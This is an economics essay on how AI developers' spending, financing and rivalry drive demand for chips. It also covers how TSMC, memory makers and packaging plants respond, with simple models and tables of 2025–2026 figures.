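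This relationship explains less of recent progress than it once did, since Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with training runs below 10^26 FLOP. But the company still uses most of its computing for research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from this filing that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 paid for training, research and internal use. No more than 27 percent of the bill went to serving paying customers.

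Anthropic had more customer demand than it could serve during this period, and it runs all its work on one shared pool of computing, so every chip it kept for research could have earned money immediately. This is good evidence that its managers expect research computing to pay off, although they could be wrong. It is weaker evidence that they expect larger training runs in particular to pay off, because the research total also includes experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

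### Paying customers

A developer needs computing each time someone uses its models. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, or nearly $7 for each dollar spent. Partner fees and marketing used another 19 cents of each dollar of revenue. With margins like these, a developer that runs short of computing has a strong reason to buy more. Anthropic did so in the third quarter, buying $5 billion of short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

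Cloud companies have seen the same demand. Third-quarter revenue grew 39 percent from a year earlier at Amazon's cloud unit and 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure, and doubled at Google Cloud. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Outside software connected to Google's models was using nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

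Some of this demand comes from other AI developers. When Anthropic rents chips from Google for research, Google Cloud's revenue rises, but the money may come from Anthropic's investors rather than from Claude's users. Cloud revenue therefore overstates how much final customers pay for AI. Token counts avoid this problem, but they can rise even when the number of tasks doesn't, because a model that writes out longer reasoning uses more tokens for the same task.

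### A race between two developers

When one AI developer buys more computing, its rivals can come under pressure to buy more too. If one developer releases a much better model, its competitors may lose customers even though their own models are as good as before. In 2025 the analyst Nikhil Lai told Bloomberg that OpenAI had forced Google to invest heavily in AI. Investors worry both that companies are spending too much and that they could fall behind by spending too little, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*.

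A simple model shows how this can raise spending. Suppose developers A and B compete for $64 billion of future profit, and each wins a share equal to its share of their combined computing. If A spends x billion dollars and B spends y billion at the same prices, then:

A's profit = 64 × x ÷ (x + y) − x

A should keep buying until another dollar of computing brings in only one more dollar of winnings. This happens when 64y ÷ (x + y)² = 1, so A's best purchase is x = 8√y − y. B follows the same rule.

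| | A spends | B spends | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 28 | 28 |
| A chooses its best purchase | 12 | 4 | 36 | 12 |
| B responds | 12 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 20.6 |
| Neither gains by changing | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

*Billions of dollars.*

If B's spending were fixed at $4 billion, A would stop at $12 billion. But B raises its spending in response, and both end up spending $16 billion. They still split the $64 billion equally, as they did at the start, but each spends four times as much. Neither would gain by cutting its spending alone. If A went back to $4 billion while B stayed at $16 billion, A's profit would fall from $16 billion to $8.8 billion.

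Anthropic's position on slowing down fits this pattern. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the company won't slow its work on frontier models on its own, because most of the measures would have to cover the whole industry, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. But a company selling shares has reasons to describe its market this way. Developers would also raise their spending together if they all saw the same growth in customers, so it's hard to tell how much of the total spending is due to rivalry.

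The model leaves out two things that could change the result. Better AI can enlarge the market, in which case some of the extra spending creates value instead of only dividing it differently. A rival can also be so far ahead that trying to catch up isn't worthwhile. If B had already spent $36 billion, A's best purchase would again be $12 billion, but if B had spent $64 billion, A would do best to buy nothing. So a race pushes spending up most when the competitors are fairly close.

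### When a race adds chips

How much computing the race adds depends on how much factories can increase output. Say developers A and B each start by buying four units of computing at $1 billion a unit, and the race raises their combined spending from $8 billion to $32 billion. If factories can make any number of units at the old price, the two developers get 32 units. If factories can't make more than eight, the price rises to $4 billion a unit and each developer still gets four. If output grows in proportion to the price, both double, and the developers get 16 units at $2 billion each.

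One developer can also gain computing at another's expense. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for NVIDIA chips that belong to SpaceX's AI unit, a competitor, and expects the full capacity by December 2026. Factories can't build many additional chips that soon, so for now the deal mostly changes who uses existing ones. Anthropic has also signed five-year leases worth about $161 billion for computing based on Google's TPUs, with more of the capacity due from 2027. Orders like the TPU leases are more likely to raise total investment, because they give suppliers time to expand and some assurance that a customer will pay, unless the suppliers would have found another buyer for the same output.

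### If computing gets cheaper

So far, spending has grown while computing has become cheaper. Better chips could also reduce spending, since buyers need fewer of them to do the same work. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is constant and FLOP/$ doubles:

computing bought = old amount × 2^elasticity

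total spending = old amount × 2^(elasticity − 1)

| Elasticity | Computing bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 0.7 times as much |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times |

A developer that needed a fixed amount of computing would have an elasticity of zero and would halve its spending if the price of computing halved. In the two-firm race, the elasticity is exactly one because the prize is fixed and only each firm's share of the computing matters, so the firms spend $32 billion in total whatever a chip costs. The elasticity can exceed one only if cheaper computing opens up new uses that would have cost too much before, such as AI agents that work on a task for hours.

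The hardware feedback loop is stronger if the elasticity is above one, because better chips bring more money into the industry, which can pay for more research. If it is below one, better chips shrink the market unless something else raises demand.

There are very few estimates of the price elasticity of demand for AI computing, and a simple calculation from Epoch AI's data shows why sales figures can't provide a good one. From 2023 to 2024, spending tripled while performance per dollar rose 23 percent. If falling prices had caused all the growth in purchases, the elasticity would have been about 6.4. The same calculation for 2025, when spending rose 63 percent and performance per dollar rose 91 percent, gives about 1.8. The elasticity probably did not drop that far in a year. Better models, new customers and rivalry also raised demand, and buyers facing a shortage can't buy as much as they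 want at the going price. The true value could be below one in both years.

Price cuts for AI services would be a better test if developers published how customers responded. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. If the price per task fell by the same percentage, customers would have to run two-thirds more tasks for revenue to stay level. Data on their response would still not give the elasticity of demand for chips, because part of the saving came from more efficient software, which reduces the computing needed for each task.

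### From revenue back to investment

More computing keeps the loop going if it brings in revenue, or at least leads investors to expect revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and about $17 billion in the third. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third, partly because of the expensive short-term computing and a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation programme. The net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor measure of the business because most of it was an accounting charge.

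Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The company books most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so it couldn't expand quickly when demand surged, and each dollar of computing brought in more revenue. The same delay will hurt the company if demand disappoints, because it will have to pay for chips it ordered when demand was stronger. Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue to support it.

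Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, of which $70 billion is due within a year. That looks manageable, since the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its ability to make the later payments depends on revenue growth. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year at the third quarter's pace, and it would have to grow by half just to match the cost of those deals, with nothing left for staff or other suppliers.

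Most of Anthropic's computing commitments are hard to cancel. An earlier draft of its IPO filing put planned spending at $518 billion or more, and Anthropic owed about 80 percent of that regardless of how much computing it used, according to a Reuters report cited in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026). The SpaceX deal is an exception, because Anthropic can cancel it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). These contracts therefore make demand for suppliers steadier than AI developers' revenue, as long as the developers can pay.

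The consultancy Bain (2025) estimated that meeting demand for computing by 2030 would take $500 billion of capital spending a year across the industry, and that cloud companies would need $2 trillion of annual revenue to sustain that spending. Even if businesses moved all their computing budgets to the cloud and reinvested their savings from AI, Bain expected revenue to fall $800 billion short. The four largest buyers alone now plan to spend almost 50% more than Bain's $500 billion.

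Bain's ratio of four dollars of revenue to one of investment describes an established cloud business. A fast-growing business builds ahead of its sales. Amazon's cloud unit, for example, spent $51 billion on capital goods in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $46 billion. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, are more optimistic about the return, calculating that services from new AI data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment in them had, at the usage rates and prices of the time. Both estimates could change quickly, because Bain did not count revenue from new kinds of AI products, and Carpinelli and colleagues assumed that the data centres would stay busy at similar prices.

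### Cash, debt and suppliers' money

Until recently the largest buyers could pay for their computing from the cash their other businesses produced, and Microsoft still can. Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about $9 billion less than its capital spending. It raised $28.7 billion by issuing notes and $12.4 billion by selling shares, and ended the quarter with $265 billion in cash and securities. Alphabet therefore chose to build faster than its operations could fund, and it could afford a shortfall of that size for several more years.

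Debt has become a major source of money for big technology companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Bank of America forecasts that the largest cloud companies' capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027 and exceed the cash from their operations by about $163 billion. Borrowing lets developers buy computing before they earn the revenue to pay for it, which speeds up the feedback loop, but they still owe the debt if the revenue never comes.

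Some of the financing does not appear in the buyer's capital spending. Meta has agreed to invest 20 percent of the $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas. Other investors provide the rest, and Meta will rent the buildings when they open in 2028 and 2029.

Suppliers are also helping their customers pay. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom, all of which sell or help design AI chips. Oracle intends to use supplier finance and advance payments from customers to reduce its upfront payments on projects. A supplier with high margins can afford this risk. If a chipmaker lends a customer $10 billion to buy chips that cost $2.9 billion to make, and is never repaid, it loses $2.9 billion in cash, although it had recorded a $10 billion sale. Such financing can support a sound purchase that banks are slow to fund. But it also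 makes orders look stronger than they would if customers had to rely on their own money, and if a customer fails, the supplier loses both the unpaid loan and future sales.

### How fragile is the demand?

In autumn 2026, investors became less willing to accept these costs. Alphabet lost about $500 billion in market value on October 29, the day after it reported its results, as its shares fell almost 13 percent. Amazon and Meta each fell about 7 percent after their reports. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5 percent, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

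Share prices are an imperfect measure of demand for computing. Alphabet's fall also followed a slowdown in search advertising, and Amazon's advertising sales and profit forecast disappointed investors. Martin reports that Microsoft's investors seemed more worried about how the company pays for its AI spending than about a lack of customers.

Some sales figures are more worrying. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter but grew only 47 percent in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for the company's products is close to saturation, which would make its commitments hard to meet. According to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026), the value of Microsoft's new commercial contracts fell 12 percent from a year earlier, and its backlog of signed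 work was $677 billion, about the same as three months before.

Chips also lose value quickly. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years. If it spends 65 percent of a $200 billion budget on such equipment, it has to recover about $22 billion a year for that year's purchases alone, and later purchases add to that amount. For this reason, Carpinelli and colleagues name short replacement cycles and uncertain demand as risks to the wider economy.

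The main reply is that capacity is still sold out. Anthropic would not have paid extra for short-term computing if it had idle chips, and a company that is short of computing can't sell much more, however many customers it has. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter could therefore reflect limited supply. Microsoft expects Azure to grow 49 to 50 percent in the final quarter of 2026, faster than in the third. It attributed a $5 billion cut in its spending plan for the year to late deliveries by other companies.

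Full data centres are good evidence of demand at today's prices, and they make a sudden collapse less likely. They are much weaker evidence of demand in 2028, when developers will need to fill far more capacity. Some of today's demand also depends on investors paying for research that may not earn anything. If they withdrew, the first cuts would probably come from companies that rely on borrowing or on help from their suppliers. Microsoft, which can still pay for its data centres out of its own earnings, could keep buying and might get its chips sooner.

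## What supply does when demand jumps

Buyers tripled their spending on AI accelerators from 2023 to 2024. In the first months of a surge like this, suppliers can do little except charge more or make customers wait. Within about a year, they can switch existing factories from making phone and PC chips to making AI chips. New factories take several years, and suppliers hesitate to build them because the demand may be gone by the time they open.

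### Higher prices and longer queues

Chips take months to make, so when a new order arrives, factories have already started most of the accelerators they will deliver over the next quarter or two. The order can change who gets those chips and what they pay, but not how many there are.

NVIDIA's gross margin rose from 57 percent in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to 73 percent the next year and 75 percent the year after, before slipping to 71 percent. At the peak, its revenue was four times its direct costs, up from about 2.3 times. Scarcity explains only part of the increase. The starting margin was unusually low because NVIDIA had written down unsold stock in 2022, when demand for gaming chips fell. It then sold far more data-centre chips, which earn higher margins. It doesn't seem to have raised the price of a given chip as the queue grew, since Epoch AI estimates that the H100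 became slightly cheaper between 2023 and 2025.

Memory makers have done even better. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in July 2026 that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). A company with that margin sells its products for about seven times their direct cost. TSMC's own margin was 67.7 percent, so it charged about three times its direct cost.

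TSMC could probably charge more. Wei joked that he would like to raise prices four- or fivefold, but said customers could not survive it. When a supplier charges less than buyers would pay, it has to divide its output some other way, and TSMC is working with customers to allocate wafers among different kinds of processor. Prices alone therefore understate the shortage of leading-edge chips.

Chip rents can move faster than purchase prices because an owner can charge more for a chip that is already running. Anthropic's expensive short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 is an example. However, a developer's average costs rise more slowly if it has booked most of its capacity in advance.

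A jump in the price of one component has a smaller effect on the price of an accelerator. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) covers NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four leading US designers of AI chips. Their spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI calculates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. Much of this rise came from chips using more memory rather than from higher memory prices, since NVIDIA's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the older H200.

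The four designers spent a little over $30 billion on high-bandwidth memory in 2025, about a sixth of world spending on accelerators. If memory makers had charged 50 percent more and designers had passed on exactly the added cost, accelerators would have cost about 8 percent more.

Higher prices weaken the feedback loop because part of each additional dollar goes to suppliers' profits instead of more chips. The developer gets less computing than it planned for, and its models improve more slowly. The profit can still help later if the supplier spends it on factories or research, but this helps most when the supplier was short of money. TSMC is not short of money. In the second quarter of 2026, its operations brought in NT$783 billion, its capital spending was NT$496 billion, and it held the equivalent of $110 billion in cash and securities. Higher prices give it confidence that demand will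 last, but it also needs time to build.

### Taking capacity from phones and PCs

Output rose soon after the surge began. Spending on the accelerators in Epoch AI's data grew from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $15.5 billion in the fourth. Epoch AI assumes that each chip's price stayed constant that year, but even if prices had doubled, buyers would have received about twice as much hardware in the fourth quarter as in the first. The additional hardware had to come from factories begun before the surge. NVIDIA was increasing production of a new chip, the H100, and could get more wafers from factories that also served other industries.

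How far this can go depends on the component. Epoch AI estimated that four AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic, meaning processor dies.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips each company sold and added the stocks that NVIDIA and AMD were holding. It used each chip's size, memory and expected manufacturing losses to calculate how many wafers and how much memory those chips required. To find their share of world supply, it divided these amounts by the world totals, adjusting for timing because factories make the logic about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaging plants do their work about 8 weeks before.

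| | World supply available for 2025 chips | Four designers' share | Most that AI output could grow by taking the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic (3–5 nm) | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% | about 8-fold |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% | about 1.1-fold |
| High-bandwidth memory | $31.6 billion | over 90% | about 1.1-fold |

*CoWoS is TSMC's method of mounting processors and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The last column treats each input as if it were the only limit.*

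The last column shows why packaging and memory held back AI chips more than logic did in 2025. If the four designers had doubled their share of advanced logic to 24 percent, everyone else's share would have fallen by only about 14 percent, but the four could not have doubled their share of packaging at any price.

There is plenty of evidence for a shortage. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory have effectively sold out, and Wei said in July 2026 that packaging was so tight it was limiting his customers' growth. The 90 percent share does not prove a shortage, because hardly anyone outside AI needs this kind of packaging, so AI companies would take most of it even if plants were half empty.

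The supply figures are also rough. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI took outside estimates for the end of each year and drew straight lines between them. Its later estimates differ somewhat, at about 11 percent for logic and 80 to 85 percent for packaging once TSMC had expanded during 2025. The main contrast still holds, because the gap between 12 percent and 80 percent is far larger than any plausible error.

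Foundries have continued to reallocate capacity since then. TSMC is converting machines from its 5-nanometre process to the newer 3-nanometre one and shifting work among three generations of factory, according to the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It also plans to close two old factories with smaller wafers and use the space for leading-edge work. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI, grew 20 percent from the previous quarter, while smartphone revenue fell 4 percent. Wei said that rising component prices were hurting consumer products, so some phone makers probably ordered fewer processors because memory had become too expensive. Smartphone revenue could therefore have fallen without TSMC turning phone makers away.

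Two developments are using up the spare capacity for logic chips. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, moves to the 3-nanometre process, where it competes for capacity with chips for the newest phones. AI agents also need more ordinary processors (CPUs) to run the software they use. Wei says almost all CPU suppliers are TSMC customers, and the CPUs TSMC makes for them use the same kind of leading-edge processes. AI accelerators therefore now compete with these CPUs for wafers.

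Moving existing capacity to AI chips gives AI developers more computing quickly, but it happens only once. It also doesn't show whether chip technology is improving, since the chips come from factories and processes that companies had already built for other customers.

### Building more

TSMC spent about $30 billion on factories and machines in 2023 and $29.8 billion in 2024, less than its average of $33 billion in 2021 and 2022. These figures follow from totals that TSMC (2026) gave in January. TSMC did not raise its investment in the year when spending on AI accelerators tripled, even though it made most of them. Other customers were still in a slump, and AI accelerators made up less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue even in 2025.

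TSMC responded later. Its capital spending rose to $40.9 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year. In July it raised the plan to between $60 billion and $64 billion, a range whose midpoint is about 52 percent above 2025 spending. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company kept that range in October. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that analysts expect more in 2027, with an average forecast of $75 billion in Bloomberg's survey, $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS.

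TSMC's main stated reason for raising its budget is strong demand from customers over several years, including for AI agents. In July it also said that machines and construction had become more expensive, as 魏 (2026) reports in *〈台積電法說〉二度上調全年展望、加碼美國投資 九大重點一文看懂*. Each new process also needs more equipment. TSMC says that capacity for the same monthly output of wafers costs substantially more to set up at 2 nanometres than at 3, and that the next process, A14, will cost more again. If the cost per wafer of capacity rose by 25 percent, 52 percent more spending would buy only about 21 percent more capacity (1.52 ÷ 1.25). The growth in TSMC's budget is therefore a poor measure of the growth in chip production.

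The money also takes years to turn into output. Wei says a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona factory by January 2026 but doesn't expect to start volume production there until the third quarter of 2027. Although it has been hurrying, the date it gave in October was only slightly earlier than the one it gave in the spring.

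| | Expansion | Time needed | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | New 3 nm factories in Taiwan (first half of 2027 and first half of 2028), Arizona (third quarter of 2027) and Japan (2028); 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027 | 3–5 years to full output | Finished clean rooms, then machines |
| Advanced packaging | About 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, with 100,000 projected for the end of 2026 | 1–2 years, judging by recent growth | Packaging plants and equipment, mostly TSMC's |
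| High-bandwidth memory | Makers sold out; shortage expected through 2027 | Years, for new production lines | Production lines and lithography machines |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML expanding capacity for 2028 | About two years from announcement | One manufacturer |

*Clean rooms are the dust-free halls in which factories process wafers. The 2 nm figure and Arizona date come from TSMC's October 2026 call.*

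TSMC's October plans include four additional factories for the 3-nanometre process, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a process once it had reached its target, and the 3-nanometre process has been in volume production since late 2022. Wei gave AI demand as the reason for the change. This is some of the clearest evidence that AI spending has increased the supply of chips, though the increase is in a four-year-old technology.

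Packaging capacity has grown fastest. Epoch AI uses outside estimates that put TSMC's capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) projects 100,000 for the end of 2026. These figures imply growth of about 160 percent in 2024, 87 percent in 2025 and 43 percent in 2026. Packaging plants can evidently expand faster than foundries. Yet demand has kept up, and Wei welcomed a rival packaging method from Intel because it would let TSMC sell more processors.

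As the packaging shortage eased in 2025, memory became the tighter limit. US export controls closed off the Chinese market for high-bandwidth memory, which gave US chip designers a larger share of the supply without increasing the total. Samsung had shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before that market closed. Since then, the US designers have grown enough to use nearly everything the three memory makers produce.

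Lithography machines could become the next limit. On TSMC's July call, an analyst mentioned that ASML had the previous day announced an expansion for 2028, and TSMC said it foresaw no bottleneck in its plans. In October its finance chief acknowledged that machine supply was tight but said the company arranges its purchases with suppliers well ahead, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電重申今年資本支出600-640億美元不變 續估三年投資高於過去* (2026). If memory makers and TSMC's smaller rivals ordered later, a shortage would probably hurt them first.

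### A surge and a three-year wait

A made-up industry shows how the delay affects prices. It makes 1 million accelerators a year at a direct cost of $8,000 each. The price is always the buyers' budget divided by the number of chips, so a budget of $20 billion makes it $20,000. In year 1 the budget doubles to $40 billion. Suppliers can raise yearly output from existing factories by 100,000 chips in year 2 and by another 100,000 in year 3. They also start building a $20 billion factory that can make 800,000 chips a year from the start of year 4.

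| Year | Buyers spend | Chips made | Price | Suppliers' income after direct costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 billion | 1.0 million | $20,000 | $12 billion |
| 1 | $40 billion | 1.0 million | $40,000 | $32 billion |
| 2 | $40 billion | 1.1 million | $36,400 | $31.2 billion |
| 3 | $40 billion | 1.2 million | $33,300 | $30.4 billion |
| 4, demand holds | $40 billion | 2.0 million | $20,000 | $24 billion |
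| 4, demand falls back | $20 billion | 2.0 million | $10,000 | $4 billion |

During the first three years, buyers spend $60 billion more than they would have without the surge and get only 300,000 more chips. If demand holds, the new factory then brings the price back to $20,000, and buyers spend twice as much as in year 0 and get twice as many chips. The factory earns $9.6 billion a year after direct costs. If its owner spreads the $20 billion cost of building it over five years, or $4 billion a year, that leaves a profit of $5.6 billion a year.

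If demand falls back to its old level as the factory opens, the chip price drops to $10,000 and the factory earns only $1.6 billion a year, well short of the $4 billion. Its owner still keeps it running, because each chip sells for more than its direct cost and closing the factory wouldn't recover the money spent building it. The older factories also earn less, since their chips sell at the same low price. No one orders another factory for some time, which leads to the next shortage.

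A glut would help any developer that still had money, because a dollar would buy twice as much computing as before the surge, even though the chips had not improved.

### Why suppliers hold back

Real factories are at least as risky as the one in the example. A plant for leading-edge chips costs tens of billions of dollars, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out, and needs staff with know-how that is hard to find or copy. Chipmakers also remember earlier cycles. Memory makers lost billions of dollars in 2023, when prices collapsed after the pandemic boom in phones and PCs. Their present margins give them a strong reason to build, but they have built too much in similar booms before.

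When Wei was asked in January 2026 whether AI demand was real, he answered, "I'm also very nervous about it." He said careless investment on this scale would be a disaster for TSMC. He had spent months talking to cloud companies, looking at evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and checking whether they could pay.

Adding up customers' orders can overstate demand even if every customer is honest. Suppose demand in 2029 will support 10 million accelerators, and three companies each expect to win half of the market. Together they will ask for 15 million. Wei said in July that he believes each customer, but that all their truths put together are "not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own forecast and checks the progress of data-centre buildings so that its chips don't end up in storage.

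A dominant supplier has another reason for caution. In the example, suppliers' combined income falls from $30.4 billion to $24 billion when the new factory opens, even though demand doesn't fall. A company that owned every factory would therefore earn more by not building, since buyers would spend $40 billion either way. This assumes a fixed budget. If cheaper chips led buyers to spend enough more, the company would gain from expanding. TSMC accounts for about 90 percent of the world's advanced-node production, so this incentive not to build could matter.

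Fear of losing business to rivals gives TSMC a reason to expand faster. Samsung has large profits from memory chips to invest, Intel has support from the US government, and Elon Musk's Terafab project aims to build a new chip factory. In October, Wei said that TSMC did not intend to leave business for others and was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity. But new competitors can't take much business quickly, because a customer needs years to test a foundry's process and adapt its designs. This gives TSMC time to see whether demand lasts.

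TSMC has also announced an additional $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the total there to $265 billion. It has given no public timetable, and Wei said the schedule would depend on the market, so the company can slow down if orders weaken. The announcement shows that TSMC expects growth, but it is much weaker evidence of future supply than the machines going into the finished Arizona building.

### Sharing the risk

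Customers can make suppliers more willing to build by taking on some of the possible loss. In the example, the new factory earns $48 billion over five years if demand holds and $8 billion if it falls back. Leaving interest aside, a new supplier with no older factories would break even on the $20 billion cost if it thought the chance of lasting demand was 30 percent:

0.3 × $48 billion + 0.7 × $8 billion = $20 billion

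Now suppose a customer pays a $6 billion deposit, which counts towards later purchases but is kept by the supplier if the customer doesn't buy. The supplier's income is still $48 billion if demand holds but rises to $14 billion if demand falls back, so the break-even chance drops to about 18 percent. With a $12 billion deposit, the supplier can't lose money. The total loss from a collapse in demand is the same in every case, but the deposit moves some or all of it to the customer.

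Some memory buyers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and even for the ASML machines to equip them. A customer that offers this must value the extra chips highly or expect the shortage to last. NVIDIA's non-cancellable orders and deposits serve the same purpose further down the supply chain.

A long contract protects the supplier less without a deposit, because the customer may later be unable to pay. The customers most eager to sign may also have the least certain revenue. Contracts don't shorten construction either, so an agreement signed today mainly affects supply from 2028 onwards.

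Subsidies could also make suppliers build more, but evidence from TSMC suggests they mainly affect location. The company says government support has helped it expand in Arizona, but it still adds most of its capacity in Taiwan. It expects its foreign factories to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later. If a subsidy only covers the extra cost of producing abroad, total capacity may hardly change.

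### An old forecast of chip output

In the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written before the boom was well under way, Davidson guessed that world chip output could grow at a continuously compounded rate of about 22 percent (about 25 percent a year) once governments and large companies recognised AI's economic value. He said he would be surprised by a rate below 10 percent or above 40 percent (11 and 49 percent a year). These figures exclude improvements in the chips themselves, which Davidson models separately.

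Davidson had no direct evidence, so he looked for comparable cases:

| Comparison | Continuous growth rate | Range Davidson drew from it |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor revenue, 2012–20 and 2018–20 | 6% and 18% | 5–20% |
| TSMC's revenue, 2011–21 and 2019–21 | 14% and 29% | 15–30% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | mostly 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Doubling the number of factories in the 2–5 years it takes to build one | 14–35% | 10–25% |

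The 22 percent is the average of the midpoints of the last three ranges. Davidson left out semiconductor revenue, judging it the least informative because weak demand had held it down.

Each of the other comparisons has an obvious weakness. TSMC could grow by taking customers and engineers from rivals, but the industry as a whole can't. Wartime governments converted existing factories to make munitions, but almost no other kind of factory can be converted to make advanced chips. The last comparison assumes that today's factories can supply enough experts to staff an equal number of new ones. Davidson called this assumption aggressive and described his numbers as wild guesses, and the reasoning supports little more than a rough estimate.

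Even so, the forecast has held up fairly well:

| | Growth over the year | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's central guess | 25% | 22% |
| Davidson's range | 11–49% | 10–40% |
| Foundry industry revenue, 2025 | 16% | 15% |
| TSMC's revenue, 2025 | 36% | 31% |
| TSMC's revenue, 2026 (company forecast) | 44% | 36% |
| Spending on AI accelerators, 2025 | 63% | 49% |
| Advanced packaging capacity, 2025 | 87% | 62% |

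*The foundry figure includes packaging, testing and the making of masks, the templates for printing circuits.*

The industry as a whole has grown more slowly than Davidson's central guess, while TSMC has grown faster. Accelerators and packaging have grown faster than the top of his range. He had seen that this could happen, but in 2023 he gave little weight to the growth of the AI chip market because he thought it probably came from displacing other chips and couldn't continue once AI used most of the industry's output. AI's 12 percent share of advanced logic suggests that in 2025 it could still grow a lot by displacing other chips.

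TSMC's revenue has grown faster than its wafer output because wafers have become more expensive as customers move to newer processes. The number of wafers has therefore grown by less than 36 or 44 percent a year, which would bring TSMC closer to Davidson's central guess. But his forecast was for a world trying as hard as it could to make more chips, and TSMC is not yet doing that because it is still worried about overbuilding. Much of the capacity it is paying for in 2026 also will not open until 2027 or later.

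In January 2026 TSMC forecast that its revenue would grow by nearly 25 percent a year from 2024 to 2029, which is almost exactly Davidson's 22 percent once both are on the same scale. Growth in the first two years has been so fast that TSMC would need only about 16 percent a year in the remaining three to meet that forecast. Wei has since said that AI demand is stronger than the forecast assumed. For leading-edge chips over the next few years, a rate in the upper half of Davidson's range now looks more likely than his central guess, unless demand drops before the new factories open.

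## How AI money and competition change chip design

A company pays its engineers to design a chip once, however many copies it sells. If sales double, each copy needs to cover only half as much of that cost, so the company can afford improvements that would have been unprofitable in a smaller market. This is one of the most direct ways AI spending could improve chips as well as increase the number made.

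### Spreading the cost of a design

Estimates of design costs vary widely. The consultancy IBS estimates that designing a fairly large chip on a 2-nanometre process costs $725 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. That includes $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, which means checking that the circuits will work. Older IBS figures in ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* rise from about $40 million at 28 nanometres to $217 million at 7 and $590 million at 3.

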